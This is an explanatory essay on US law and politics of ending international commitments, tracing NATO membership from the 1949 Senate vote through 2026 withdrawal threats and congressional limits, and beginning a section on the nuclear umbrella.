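# US international commitments that survived every change of administration

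## How the United States makes international commitments and how a new president can end them

The United States has thousands of agreements with other countries, on matters from postal exchange to war. A president can leave most of them, and recent presidents have left several. On 7 January 2026 Donald Trump directed withdrawal from more than 60 agreements and organisations at once, according to Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*

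Some commitments have nevertheless stayed in force through every change of the president's party since the United States made them, and five stand out. Two concern defence. The United States belongs to NATO (the North Atlantic Treaty Organization), its alliance with Canada and most of Europe, and it promises to defend allies with nuclear weapons if necessary, a promise specialists call extended nuclear deterrence or the nuclear umbrella. The third, the Nonproliferation Treaty, limits the spread of nuclear weapons. The fourth, the Montreal Protocol, phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The fifth, the protocol's Kigali Amendment, phases down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that do not destroy the ozone layer but warm the climate.

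US law partly explains why these commitments lasted. It determines who must agree before a commitment takes effect and who can end it, who are often not the same people.

### The four forms of a US promise

An Article II treaty is named after the article of the Constitution that provides for it. The executive branch negotiates and signs the text, two-thirds of the senators present must consent, and the president then ratifies it, usually by depositing a document with the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a guide written for Congress, explains that the Senate can attach conditions to its consent, and that the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them. The two-thirds rule lets a minority of senators block a treaty. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea went to the Senate in 1994, and *Treaties'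 End* (Hathaway, 2008) described how a small, determined opposition had held it up for more than a decade.

A congressional-executive agreement binds the country as firmly as a treaty under international law, but it needs only an ordinary statute, which passes with a majority in each house. Congress can authorise such agreements in advance, as it did for postal arrangements in 1792, or approve one the president has already negotiated. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took this form.

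The president can make a sole executive agreement without a vote in Congress, relying on powers that the Constitution gives the office directly. The 1973 agreement that ended US participation in the Vietnam War was made this way. A sole executive agreement is binding internationally, but courts have ranked it below a conflicting federal statute on matters within Congress's authority. Presidents also make agreements under the authority of an existing treaty, often to settle the details of military bases abroad.

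A political commitment, such as a joint statement or declaration, has no legal force. The best-known example is the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 countries made promises on borders, human rights and military confidence-building. Political commitments can still come to seem binding, which has worried the Senate. In 1969 its foreign relations committee complained of "commitment by accretion", in which presidents repeat an assurance to a country until it seems as solemn as a treaty. The Senate then resolved that a national commitment should come only from a treaty or a law. The resolution had no legal effect, and presidents continued to make such promises. Since September 2023 a statute has required the executive branch to report significant non-binding instruments to Congress, except those that rest on defence or intelligence authorities.

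Mulligan cites estimates that more than 90% of US international agreements are executive agreements of some kind. Habit explains much of the choice between forms. Mutual defence and arms control agreements have traditionally gone to the Senate as treaties, while most trade agreements go to both houses. Hathaway found no rational basis for the overall pattern and traced it to historical accidents. Courts have mostly avoided ruling on the choice. When opponents of NAFTA argued that it should have gone to the Senate as a treaty, a federal appeals court held in 2001 that the question was political and not for judges to decide.

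### Who can end a promise

A president acting alone can end a political commitment or a sole executive agreement. Presidents have joined and left the Paris Agreement on climate change in quick succession, without needing a vote in Congress. Barack Obama joined it, Donald Trump left, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump gave notice of withdrawal again on 27 January 2025, with effect a year later, according to the United Nations' *C.N.71.2025.TREATIES-XXVII.7.d (Depositary Notification)* (2025). Lawyers differ on how to classify the agreement. Nevitt and Patel call it a sole executive agreement, while the Obama administration defended joining it on a mix of legal authorities.

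How a president can leave a congressional-executive agreement depends largely on the statute that authorised it. The 1948 law that took the United States into the World Health Organization allows withdrawal on one year's notice. The first Trump administration gave notice in 2020, and Biden cancelled the withdrawal on his first day in office, before the year had run out. The law authorising NAFTA set no such terms. In 2018 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose legal advice binds the executive branch, concluded that Trump could therefore leave NAFTA without asking Congress. Some scholars objected that the Constitution gives Congress control of foreign commerce. The dispute never reached a court, because a new agreement replaced NAFTA.

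Hathaway concluded that a congressional-executive agreement could in principle be a more reliable promise than a treaty, because Congress can write strict exit rules into the law that approves it. Researchers have since tested this claim against how long actual agreements have lasted.

Many treaties contain a clause that allows a party to withdraw after giving notice. The clause in the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty on which the Paris Agreement rests, is typical. A country that has been a party for three years can withdraw by written notification, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later. The United States gave notice on 27 February 2026 and will cease to be a party on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026). The clause makes withdrawal lawful but delays it, so a president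 who gives notice late in a term may leave the final decision to a successor.

A treaty's withdrawal clause settles the matter between countries, but not who inside the United States has the power to invoke it. The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one, so the procedure has developed through practice. In 1798, shortly before hostilities with France, Congress ended four French treaties by statute, which Thomas Jefferson took as support for the view that only the legislature could end treaties. Congress never again ended a treaty directly in this way. During the nineteenth century it usually authorised or instructed the president to give notice, or approved a notice afterwards. Presidents began ending treaties on their own around 1900. This became far more common under Franklin Roosevelt and was the normal method by the end of the twentieth century.

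### *Goldwater v. Carter* and the 2020 opinion

The leading challenge to this practice came in 1978, when Jimmy Carter recognised the government in Beijing and gave notice ending the 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. Gillman, Graber and Whittington recount in *Goldwater v. Carter* that a district court agreed with the plaintiffs that historical practice required the Senate to take part. A court of appeals reversed that decision. In December 1979 the U.S. Supreme Court set aside the appeal ruling and ordered the case dismissed, without hearing oral argument.

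No opinion had the support of five justices. William Rehnquist, joined by three others, considered the dispute a political question that courts should never decide, because the Constitution supplied no rule and Congress had its own powers to respond, such as control over funding and the appointment of ambassadors. Lewis Powell voted to dismiss on the much narrower ground that Congress had taken no official action against Carter, so the branches were not yet in real conflict. If Congress did formally challenge a president, Powell wrote, the Court would have a duty to resolve the issue. Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result and gave no reasons. Harry Blackmun and Byron White wanted full argument first. William Brennan was the only justice who would have upheld Carter's action, and he relied on the fact that the treaty presupposed recognition of Taiwan's government, which is a matter for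 the president alone. His reasoning would not support a president's withdrawal from a treaty unconnected with recognition.

Lower courts have since preferred Rehnquist's view. They dismissed a suit over Ronald Reagan's termination of a treaty with Nicaragua, and in 2002 they dismissed one by 32 members of Congress over George W. Bush's exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences. But Congress had not passed a law against the president's action in either case, or in *Goldwater*. Courts have not yet decided the situation Powell had in mind, in which a president defies a statute. The question matters because Congress has now passed a law restricting withdrawal from NATO.

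The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory and leave the treaty on six months' notice. In 2019 Congress required the secretaries of state and defense to inform it 120 days before the United States gave such notice. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting the 120 days. Its legal defense is in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020).

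The Office argued that the president alone speaks for the country to foreign governments, that the president also carries out its treaties, and that invoking a withdrawal clause involves both powers. It then cited *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make a president contradict an earlier decision about recognising a foreign state's sovereignty. The Office reasoned that the power to leave a treaty is likewise exclusive to the president, so Congress can neither forbid nor delay withdrawal. Earlier administrations had claimed the power to leave treaties, but none had claimed that Congress could not limit it.

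The opinion's argument looks weakest where it moves from recognition to treaty exit. In *Zivotofsky* the Court relied partly on Congress having no power resembling recognition, whereas the Constitution expressly gives the Senate a share in making treaties. The opinion also does not bind courts. Most scholars take a more modest view, which the American Law Institute set out in 2018 in its *Restatement (Fourth)* of foreign relations law. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* summarises this view as allowing the president to leave a treaty if international law permits the exit and neither the Senate's resolution of consent nor a statute has limited it.

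Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, by contrast proposes a "mirror image rule", under which leaving an agreement should require the same kind of approval as joining it. The disagreement is over whether ending a treaty is like repealing a law, which requires Congress, or like dismissing a Senate-confirmed official, which the president can do alone. No court has adopted Koh's rule, and for now a president who faces no statutory limit can expect to succeed in withdrawing alone.

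### What remains after withdrawal

Leaving a treaty does not repeal the laws that Congress passed to carry it out. Many treaty provisions have no effect in US courts until Congress enacts an implementing statute. Only Congress can repeal that statute, by a bill that the president signs or that both houses pass over a veto. To implement the Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, Congress made it a crime to use chemical weapons. If a president left the convention, the country's obligation to the other parties would end, but using chemical weapons would still be a crime under US law. The Office of Legal Counsel claimed that the president has exclusive power to leave treaties, but it treated Congress's authority over domestic law as a separate matter.

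Under *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), Congress can sometimes pass a statute to implement a treaty where it would otherwise lack the power. Such a statute would be open to constitutional challenge once the treaty ended, although one that rested on Congress's ordinary power over commerce would not have that problem. Even if a statute remains in force, an administration can enforce it weakly.

Withdrawal may also be reversible. Two lawyers argue in Just Security that the Senate's 1992 consent to the UNFCCC still stands, so a future president could rejoin without a new vote, and Nevitt and Patel agree. Scientific American reported that other lawyers think the consent lapses when the country leaves.

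### Three senses of survival

Suppose the United States ratifies a treaty with a small island state, promising to keep two rescue ships in its waters and to send them out in any storm. A new president leaves the treaty in force but brings the ships home. The commitment formally survives, because the United States is still legally bound, but performance has stopped. Now suppose instead that the ships stay and still go out in storms, but the president says that American crews should not drown for foreign fishermen. Performance continues, but credibility has fallen, because the islanders no longer expect the ships to come in a severe storm and start buying their own rescue ships.

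In 2025, the United States was still a party to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), but it stayed away from key meetings and failed to submit a mandatory report on its greenhouse gas emissions. Just Security called the United States a "de facto non-Party".

### Four features that might explain survival

Support in both parties is the most obvious possible reason for a commitment to survive. Such support exists when legislators, officials and organised groups on both sides would lose something or suffer politically if the commitment ended. Evidence of it would be recent actions that involve a sacrifice, such as votes against a president of one's own party, or funding that Congress continues whichever party controls it. A lopsided vote at the outset is weak evidence of lasting support. The Senate approved the UNFCCC without opposition in 1992, but Congress passed no law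 to prevent the US exit 34 years later.

Domestic industry benefit is a gain that US firms get from the commitment and would lose if it ended. One should be able to name the firms and the market at stake. It helps if the firms have lobbied or testified for the commitment, since companies that merely tolerate a rule will not fight to keep it.

Treaty form is the easiest factor to check, because it requires the Senate's consent by a two-thirds vote and ratification by the president. It might protect a commitment by showing broad support at the start, or by making a president reluctant to be seen discarding it. But the law of withdrawal does not reliably give the Senate a vote on leaving a treaty.

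Institutional embedding covers the staff, budgets, bases, plans, rules and habits that develop around a commitment. One can recognise it by asking what a government would have to close, move, cancel or repeal to leave, and how long that would take. An implementing statute counts as embedding, not treaty form, because Congress can pass the same law with or without a treaty. The features overlap in practice. For example, a military base is a form of embedding, but the contracts to run it also give firms and their legislators a reason to defend the alliance.

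### The five cases

The presidency has changed parties eleven times since 1949: in 1953, 1961, 1969, 1977, 1981, 1993, 2001, 2009, 2017, 2021 and 2025. The table counts from the year the treaty took effect for NATO and the Nonproliferation Treaty, and from US ratification for the two environmental agreements.

| Commitment | Start date | Legal form | Changes of party survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO membership | 1949 | Article II treaty | 11 |
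| Extended nuclear deterrence | No single date; the main defence treaties behind it date from 1949 to 1960 | Political commitment resting on defence treaties | 10 or 11, depending on the date chosen |
| Nonproliferation Treaty | 1970 (signed 1968) | Article II treaty | 8 |
| Montreal Protocol | 1988 (in force 1989) | Article II treaty with an implementing statute | 6 |
| Kigali Amendment | 2022 | Article II treaty amendment with an implementing statute | 1 |

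These counts measure only formal survival, and the tests were not equally hard, since most incoming presidents had no wish to leave NATO or the Nonproliferation Treaty. The Kigali Amendment is the weakest of the five cases because it has survived only one change of party, in January 2025, little more than two years after ratification. The next scheduled opportunity for another is January 2029.

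## NATO membership since 1949

None of the five commitments has lasted longer than NATO membership. The 1949 treaty took the United States into its first peacetime military alliance outside the Western Hemisphere, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. Most presidents have had no wish to leave, so the best evidence of the commitment's strength comes from the few occasions when a powerful politician wanted to shrink or end it, and from the years after the alliance's original enemy, the Soviet Union, collapsed.

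### What the treaty obliges the United States to do

Under Article 5 of the *North Atlantic Treaty* (1949), NATO members agree to treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Each must then help the victim by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". Members therefore have to act but can choose how, so one government could send an army and another could send ammunition and field hospitals, and both could say they had complied.

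Article 6 limits the mutual-defense promise to attacks on the members' territory in Europe and North America, Turkey, their islands in the North Atlantic north of the Tropic of Cancer, and their forces, ships and aircraft in that area or the Mediterranean. The Strait of Hormuz, which caused the worst quarrel in 2026, lies outside the area covered.

Under Article 11, members carry out the treaty "in accordance with their respective constitutional processes". This preserves Congress's power to declare war, so an attack on Estonia would not by itself put the United States at war. Article 3 commits members to maintain their capacity to resist attack, through their own efforts and mutual aid, but sets no level of spending. The treaty does not require the United States to keep troops in Europe.

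Since August 1969, when the treaty had been in force for twenty years, Article 13 has allowed any member to leave one year after giving notice to the US government, which keeps the treaty's records and must inform the other members. If a president decided to leave, the US government would in effect receive its own notice.

### The Senate vote of 1949

Harry Truman's Democratic administration wrote the treaty under close Senate scrutiny. Its most important Republican partner was Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan, a former isolationist who chaired the foreign relations committee in 1948. That June, large majorities of both parties in the Senate passed a resolution he had written in favour of collective defence arrangements. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of the North Atlantic Treaty and Subsequent Accessions*, a history written for the committee in 1997, describes the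 final text as a compromise between European governments, which wanted an explicit promise of military help, and senators, who wanted something vaguer.

Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the committee that Article 5 would not put the United States at war automatically. When Bourke Hickenlooper, a Republican from Iowa, asked whether the country would have to station substantial numbers of troops in Europe more or less permanently, Acheson answered with "a clear and absolute 'No'". The committee approved the treaty 13-0.

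Democrats Tom Connally and Brien McMahon and Republicans Vandenberg and Henry Cabot Lodge led the supporters on the Senate floor. Robert Taft, a Republican from Ohio, led the objection to cost because he believed the treaty obliged the United States to arm Western Europe at American expense. Other opponents feared that Congress would lose its say over war. The Senate rejected three proposed reservations on these points, the closest by 21-74, and consented to the treaty by 82-13 on 21 July 1949.

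Acheson's 1949 assurance that the treaty would not require large numbers of American troops in Europe held for less than eighteen months. After North Korea attacked the South in June 1950, Truman sent large forces to Europe and put them under an integrated command led by an American general. The Senate argued about this for months. In April 1951 it backed Truman by 69-21, but cautioned against sending more troops without its approval and called on the Europeans to make a realistic effort of their own. Complaints about European free-riding are thus almost as old as the alliance. The garrison and the command structure, which now do much to keep the United States in NATO, were not part of what the Senate approved in 1949.

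Opposition in the Senate soon shrank. In 1952 the Senate approved the admission of Greece and Turkey by 73-2. It had first approved it by voice vote with six senators in the chamber, and had to ask the president to send the document back so it could vote again. The Senate approved West Germany's admission by 76-2 in 1955, and no senator spoke against Spain's in 1982.

### The Mansfield amendments

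The first serious threat was a proposal to cut the number of US troops in Europe. Mike Mansfield, the Democratic Senate majority leader from Montana, had pressed for years to bring many of them home. In May 1971 he introduced an amendment to a bill extending conscription. The amendment would have barred spending on more than 150,000 military personnel in Europe after 1971, roughly halving the force.

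His timing was good, because the Vietnam War had made overseas commitments unpopular and a currency crisis had just strengthened his argument that the garrison cost too much. Time's *The New Attack on Presidential Power*, published in the week before the vote, quoted a White House aide who admitted "we may lose" and said there was no fallback position. Richard Nixon, a Republican, summoned former officials of both parties to the White House. They included Acheson, who had ruled out a permanent garrison in 1949 and now called it "absolutely asinine" to cut the garrison unilaterally. Nixon's Democratic predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, also spoke out against the amendment.

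A few days before the vote, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, unintentionally gave wavering senators a reason to wait. In a speech in Georgia, he invited NATO to negotiate troop reductions on both sides. Averell Harriman, a veteran Democratic diplomat who sympathised with Mansfield's frustration, argued in *An Unwise Reaction to Unwise Policies* that it would be highly irresponsible to cut forces while Moscow was offering to bargain over them. A news article in the Congressional Record (1971) reported that many senators had come to the same view.

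The amendment failed 36-61 on 19 May, according to the roll-call database Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 53* (1971). Only five Republicans supported it. Compromises lost by wider margins. A substitute from Charles Mathias, a Maryland Republican, called only for negotiations on mutual cuts and lost 24-73, according to Voteview. A proposal by Frank Church, a Democrat, to cap troops at 250,000 lost 15-81.

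Mansfield lost by a wide margin, but the coalition against him was weaker than that margin suggests. Most of his votes came from the party that controlled the Senate, and the White House had expected a close result until Brezhnev spoke. Mansfield lost because the president lobbied hard to keep the troops in Europe and held nearly all of his own party. A president who wanted the troops home would not do the same. The vote also did not fix the size of the force for long. Nixon's officials warned that the alliance would collapse if the force were cut to a level nearly twice the roughly 80,000 American troops now in Europe.

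### Losing the Soviet enemy

Senators had given the Soviet threat as the reason for joining NATO, and the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. By 1997, the Congressional Research Service noted, Americans agreed that Europe faced no Soviet-style threat as broadly as they had once agreed that it did. The United States withdrew around two-thirds of its troops from Europe during the decade but stayed a member, which suggests that the alliance served more than that one purpose. It also backed the admission of Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, which the Senate approved 80-19 in 1998.

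In *Institutional Assets and Adaptability* (2000), Celeste Wallander, a political scientist who later became a senior Pentagon official, argued that NATO outlasted the Cold War because enough of its assets could serve new purposes, and that an alliance without such assets would have withered. By assets she meant an institution's rules, procedures and working arrangements. Institutions are hard to build, so governments prefer to reuse an old one if its assets suit their new problems. Some assets serve a single purpose, such as a plan to stop Soviet tanks in central Germany, which is little use once the tanks have gone. NATO's general assets included an integrated command, joint force planning, common infrastructure and a habit of constant consultation. These were as useful for running a peacekeeping force in Bosnia or training the armies of former enemies as for defending the Rhine.

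Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist theorist, predicted in 1993 that NATO would not last many more years. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he attributed its survival to American interests more than to the strength of the institution. He argued that the United States kept the alliance alive, including its command and committees, because it was a means of influencing the foreign and military policies of European states.

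Both theories predict that NATO would survive the 1990s, because its assets were useful and Washington wanted the alliance, so that decade cannot settle this argument. Their predictions differ only when the institution still works but the president sees little benefit in it for the United States. That situation did not arise until Donald Trump took office.

### Trump's first term

Trump had complained for years that allies relied on American protection and failed to pay for their own. The charge was familiar; Dwight Eisenhower had warned them in 1953 that "the American well can run dry". But Trump was the first president to treat membership itself as open to question.

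Congress responded mostly with gestures of support for NATO. In February 2018, Senators Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, and Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, revived the dormant Senate NATO Observer Group to keep senators outside the national security committees informed about allied spending, military capabilities and the admission of new members (Office of Senator Thom Tillis, 2018). Both denied that Trump had prompted the move. But when Trump clashed with allies over spending that July, Senate leaders added ten members within a week, including Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican (The Hill, *Senate adds members to pro-NATO group*). In January 2019, the House voted 357-22 for a bill to deny funds for withdrawal, but the Senate never took it up.

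In 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would remove about 12,000 troops from Germany. Congress included restrictions on the move in its annual defence act, Trump vetoed the act, and on 1 January 2021 the Senate completed the override by 81-13. It was the only veto that Congress overrode in Trump's first term, and most Republican senators voted against a president of their own party. The vote doesn't measure support for NATO alone, since the act also covered military pay and Trump had objected to other parts of it. Joe Biden then stopped the withdrawal.

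In 2023, while Trump was running for president again, Marco Rubio and Tim Kaine, a Democrat from Virginia, persuaded Congress to restrict withdrawal from the North Atlantic Treaty. Their provision became section 1250A of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024.

### From the Strait of Hormuz to December 2026

At a summit in The Hague in June 2025, early in Trump's second term, the allies promised to spend 5% of national income on defence by 2035, and Trump said NATO was "not a ripoff". In early 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran without consulting the alliance, and many members refused to help reopen the Strait of Hormuz. On 1 April Trump told reporters of his "disgust with NATO" and said he was "absolutely" considering withdrawing the United States. The remark led to speculation that he would announce a withdrawal in a televised address that night,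 but he did not, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026).

The allies were within their rights, because Article 5 covers attacks on members within the treaty area and has never obliged them to join a war that one of them starts elsewhere. The United States had relied on the same distinction in the 1950s, when Eisenhower refused to rescue a besieged French force in Vietnam and later forced Britain and France to give up their attack on Egypt.

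A week after Trump's remarks, ten senators, four of them Republicans, issued a statement supporting NATO. They praised Trump for getting allies to spend more and noted that the law did not let him leave the alliance without the Senate's approval, according to the text in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Shaheen, Tillis Lead Bipartisan Senators in Reaffirming Bipartisan Support for NATO*. Bloomberg Government's *NATO Gets Bipartisan Show of Senate Backing Amid Trump Criticism* (2026) dates the statement to 9 April.

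The administration meanwhile pursued a less dramatic policy that its officials call "NATO 3.0". The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, announced the plan in February 2026. It has Europeans take over most of the conventional defence of their continent while the United States provides more limited support. Scripps News' *Hegseth's Brussels broadside* (2026) reported that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, opened a six-month review of US forces in Europe on 18 June. By the end of June, the Council on Foreign Relations' *In Ankara, Europe Faces an Accelerating U.S. Decoupling From NATO* judged that the quarrel over Iran was speeding up the American pullback.

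NATO leaders met in Ankara in July. Trump went to hold allies to their spending promises, according to AP's *Trump won big spending promises from NATO last year* (2026). He arrived visibly irritated, Taussig recalled in *NATO 3.0* (2026), but the summit ended with a communiqué that reaffirmed Article 5 and a press conference in which he spoke of "tremendous love" among the leaders. Canada and the European members reported an extra $139 billion of defence spending in 2025.

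The calm did not last, but the United States took no formal step towards leaving NATO that autumn. In early October, senior officials told Raufoglu (2026), for *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push 'NATO Shield' Bill*, that Washington had "no plans" to abandon its allies but might reconsider its relations with any member that refused to let American forces use bases or airspace. The administration disputed reports that it would withdraw as many as 40,000 troops, saying it had made no final plan.

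In December the threat to withdraw troops became tied to an unrelated budget fight. Cook (2026) reported in *Pete Hegseth memo pulls troops from Europe, ends Ukraine aid in shutdown* that the Pentagon had drafted a memo saying it would begin moving an unspecified number of troops out of Europe if Congress failed to fund the government by midnight on 11 December. On 7 December Trump also said that a shutdown would force him to move troops out of Europe, Asia and Africa. The results of Hegseth's review had been due at the start of the month, but the Pentagon had not announced any decisions by 8 December.

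This record tests the argument between Wallander and Waltz better than the 1990s did. If a president's view of US interests alone decided membership, Trump would have left NATO in April 2026, but he stayed. His officials' reasons for keeping a presence in Europe sound like Wallander's. Hegseth said in December that the United States must keep its access to European bases and be able to reach other regions from them. Cook reports that bases in Europe give early warning of Russian submarines approaching the American coast, and that the US presence, first established to stop the Soviet army, has also been useful in the Iran war, with hospitals in Germany treating wounded Americans.

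But much of that value lies in American bases on allied soil, which depend on agreements with the host countries as well as on NATO. The integrated command and joint planning belong to the alliance itself, but they did nothing for Trump in the Strait of Hormuz because the other members refused to let him use them there. General assets can serve a new purpose only if the members agree on one. A realist could defend Waltz's theory by replying that the national interest never changed and that Trump only complained about it, but this defense would make the theory impossible to refute. The evidence best fits a more limited claim, that NATO's assets make it harder to leave than to stay, which is enough to keep a president who is annoyed with the alliance from withdrawing. It is still unknown whether they would stop a president determined to leave.

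### What the limits set by Congress are worth

Section 1250A forbids the president to suspend, terminate, denounce or withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty unless two-thirds of the senators present agree or Congress passes a law allowing it. It bars federal spending to support an unauthorised withdrawal, and it requires the president to consult the foreign affairs committees and notify them at least 180 days before acting. Tillis relies on this section when he says that the president "can certainly cause problems, but cannot by himself negate" the treaty.

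The Council on Foreign Relations points out that section 1250A may be unconstitutional, because Congress cannot use a statute to take a power that the Constitution gives the president. To challenge the law, a president would use the argument in the Office of Legal Counsel's 2020 opinion on the Open Skies Treaty. That opinion rejected a provision that only imposed a delay, and section 1250A goes further.

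Congress has the better case on the merits. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the expressed will of Congress. He can then win only by showing that the power is his alone, which is hard because the Senate shares in making treaties. Justice Powell voted to dismiss Goldwater's suit in 1979 because Congress had taken no official position, and Section 1250A removes that obstacle.

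It is harder to get a court to rule that way. The Supreme Court has held that individual members of Congress can rarely sue over a loss of legislative power, so a whole chamber would probably have to bring the case, and section 1250A sets out no procedure for doing that. A court might also follow Justice Rehnquist and refuse to decide. The ban on spending offers limited protection because a notice of withdrawal costs almost nothing to send.

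The one-year delay in Article 13 may protect membership better than the statute does, because it would give Congress and the courts time to act. A president who gave notice after 20 January 2028 would also leave the final decision to a successor.

The defense act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, separately restricts cuts that would leave fewer than 76,000 US troops in Europe. About 80,000 are there now, so the Pentagon can in theory withdraw only a few thousand, Cook notes. But the administration can go below 76,000 for up to 45 days, or for longer if the defense secretary and the US commander in Europe certify that the cut serves national security and that they have consulted the allies. The act also protects the tradition that an American serves as NATO's top military commander.

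Congress has a stronger legal case here than it does on withdrawal, because the Constitution expressly empowers it to raise and fund the armed forces. A president would answer that the commander in chief decides where to deploy them. The December memo suggests another way to avoid the floor, which is to argue that a lapse in funding leaves the Pentagon no choice.

A bill now before the House would tighten the rules on leaving NATO. Jimmy Panetta, a Democrat from California, and Joe Wilson, a Republican from South Carolina, introduced the NATO Shield Act on 24 September 2026. As Raufoglu describes it, a president would have to consult Congress within 72 hours of considering withdrawal and submit a report on the legal basis, strategic reasons and likely consequences. Any step towards withdrawal would lapse after 30 days unless Congress approved it. The bill repeats section 1250A's ban on funding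 a withdrawal and adds fast procedures for congressional votes and court review.

The route to court is the most useful addition because it addresses the weakest part of the existing law. The bill also treats leaving NATO as a decision about war, over which Congress has its own powers. This would give Congress's lawyers a second argument against a claim of exclusive presidential power. The 30-day rule is less certain to work, because it is unclear whether an American statute could cancel a notice under international law once the other members had received it. The bill will expire if it is not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors could introduce it again, but Trump could veto a new version.

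### How much depends on a few senators

Such laws need members of Congress to pass and defend them, and several of the most active are leaving. Neither Shaheen nor Tillis ran again in 2026. The Observer Group they led has no basis in law, and its future depends on whom party leaders choose to replace them, according to NOTUS's *The Senate's NATO Backstop Is About to Lose Its Biggest Champions*. Tillis called the group's success "very much personality-driven". In June 2025, the pair introduced a bill to make it permanent. U.S. Senate's *To establish the Senate NATO Observer Group, and for other purposes* (2025) would have each party's leader appoint up to seven senators and a co-chair in every new Congress. The bill stalled, though Tillis said that nobody objects to the group and that senators disagree only about which committees should control it.

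The history of the Senate NATO Observer Group suggests that NATO could survive without it. Senate leaders created the group in 1997 to handle the admission of new members and revived it in 2002, and it disbanded in 2007 because no more enlargements were coming, according to Eastern NC Now's *Tillis & Shaheen Announce Re-establishment of Senate NATO Observer Group*. During the eleven years without it, the alliance carried on and the Senate approved Montenegro's admission 97-2. Shaheen and Tillis credit the group with speeding the approval of Finland and Sweden in 2022. That is plausible, but the Senate voted 95-1 five months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so approval probably did not depend on the group. The group matters more for credibility, because allied governments have used it to hear a second opinion from Washington when the president alarmed them.

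The wider loss is among Republicans. *The Atlanticist Generation Leaves Congress* (Gaffin and Kreynovich, 2026) lists the departures after the November midterm elections. Mitch McConnell, Mike McCaul and Don Bacon did not run again. John Cornyn, who faced a challenger in the Republican primary, is also leaving. Mike Turner, Brian Fitzpatrick and Susan Collins lost their seats. Of the four Republican senators who signed the April statement, only Lisa Murkowski and John Curtis will remain in January.

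These Republicans had sometimes suffered for their position. In the summer of 2026, some House Republicans joined Democrats in a discharge petition, which forces a vote against the Speaker's wishes, and passed more than $1.3 billion in aid to Ukraine. Sanctions on Russia later passed the Senate 86-12 and the House 262-159. Ukraine is not a NATO member, but these votes show that a large bloc would still defy the White House on European security.

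Democrats will control both chambers from January, which makes a pro-NATO bill easier to pass. Overriding a veto would still take two-thirds of each chamber, and therefore the votes of many Republicans. Gaffin and Kreynovich also doubt that the new Democrats will make NATO a high priority.

Republican legislators who support NATO have less backing from their voters than Democrats do. In a Pew Research Center survey from the spring of 2024, about three-quarters of Democrats had a favourable view of NATO, compared with 43% of Republicans. The figures predate Trump's second term and the quarrel over Iran. Even then, a Republican senator who defended the alliance supported it more than the party's voters did, and such a senator is harder to replace than one who follows the voters' views.

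### Membership, performance and credibility

The formal commitment is intact because the United States has not given notice of withdrawal under Article 13. A president who tried to withdraw would face a statute restricting withdrawal, a one-year wait and probably a lawsuit.

The United States performs less well as a member than it did two years ago, but it still does most of what members do. It attends summits, takes part in planning and keeps tens of thousands of troops in Europe. Since the treaty sets no troop level, even a deep cut would not breach it. The danger is that American forces will shrink faster than European forces can replace them. Taussig supports the push for higher European spending but criticises the administration for changing deployments without coordinating with allies.

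The credibility of the US commitment has suffered most. Taussig describes a crisis of confidence in US leadership across much of the alliance and traces it to the threats to leave, the uncoordinated troop moves and Trump's demand for Greenland, a territory of NATO member Denmark. French president Emmanuel Macron said in April that daily doubts about a country's commitment empty the alliance of its substance. Higher European defense spending may reflect distrust of Washington, but it may equally reflect fear of Russia or respect for Trump's demands.

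Section 1250A can keep the United States in the treaty, but Congress can do little by law to make a president defend an ally. Article 5 leaves each member to decide what help it will send. A president could stay in NATO, respond to an attack on Lithuania by sending only humanitarian supplies, and claim to have kept the promise.

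## The promise to defend allies with nuclear weapons

Neither the North Atlantic Treaty nor the other treaties behind the nuclear umbrella mention nuclear weapons. Under the 1953 treaty with South Korea, each country declares that it would "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes" if the other came under attack in the Pacific area. The 1951 treaty with Australia and New Zealand (ANZUS) and the 1960 treaty with Japan use almost the same words. Like Article 5, they leave it to the president to decide what help to send.

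The Senate never voted on a promise to defend an ally with nuclear weapons. Presidents and their officials made that promise in statements and have repeated it ever since. In 1975 Gerald Ford and the Japanese prime minister, Takeo Miki, announced that the US nuclear deterrent contributed to Japan's security. South Korea first received a written promise of the nuclear umbrella in 1978, in the communiqué of an annual meeting of defence ministers. NATO's leaders call the alliance's strategic nuclear forces, "particularly those of the United States", the supreme guarantee of their security.

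The wording has hardly changed since. In June 2026 American officials reaffirmed that the United States would defend Japan with its full range of capabilities, "including nuclear" (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on the June 2026 Japan-U.S. Extended Deterrence Dialogue*, 2026). They gave South Korea the same assurance a day later. These statements leave open whether or when a president would use the weapons.

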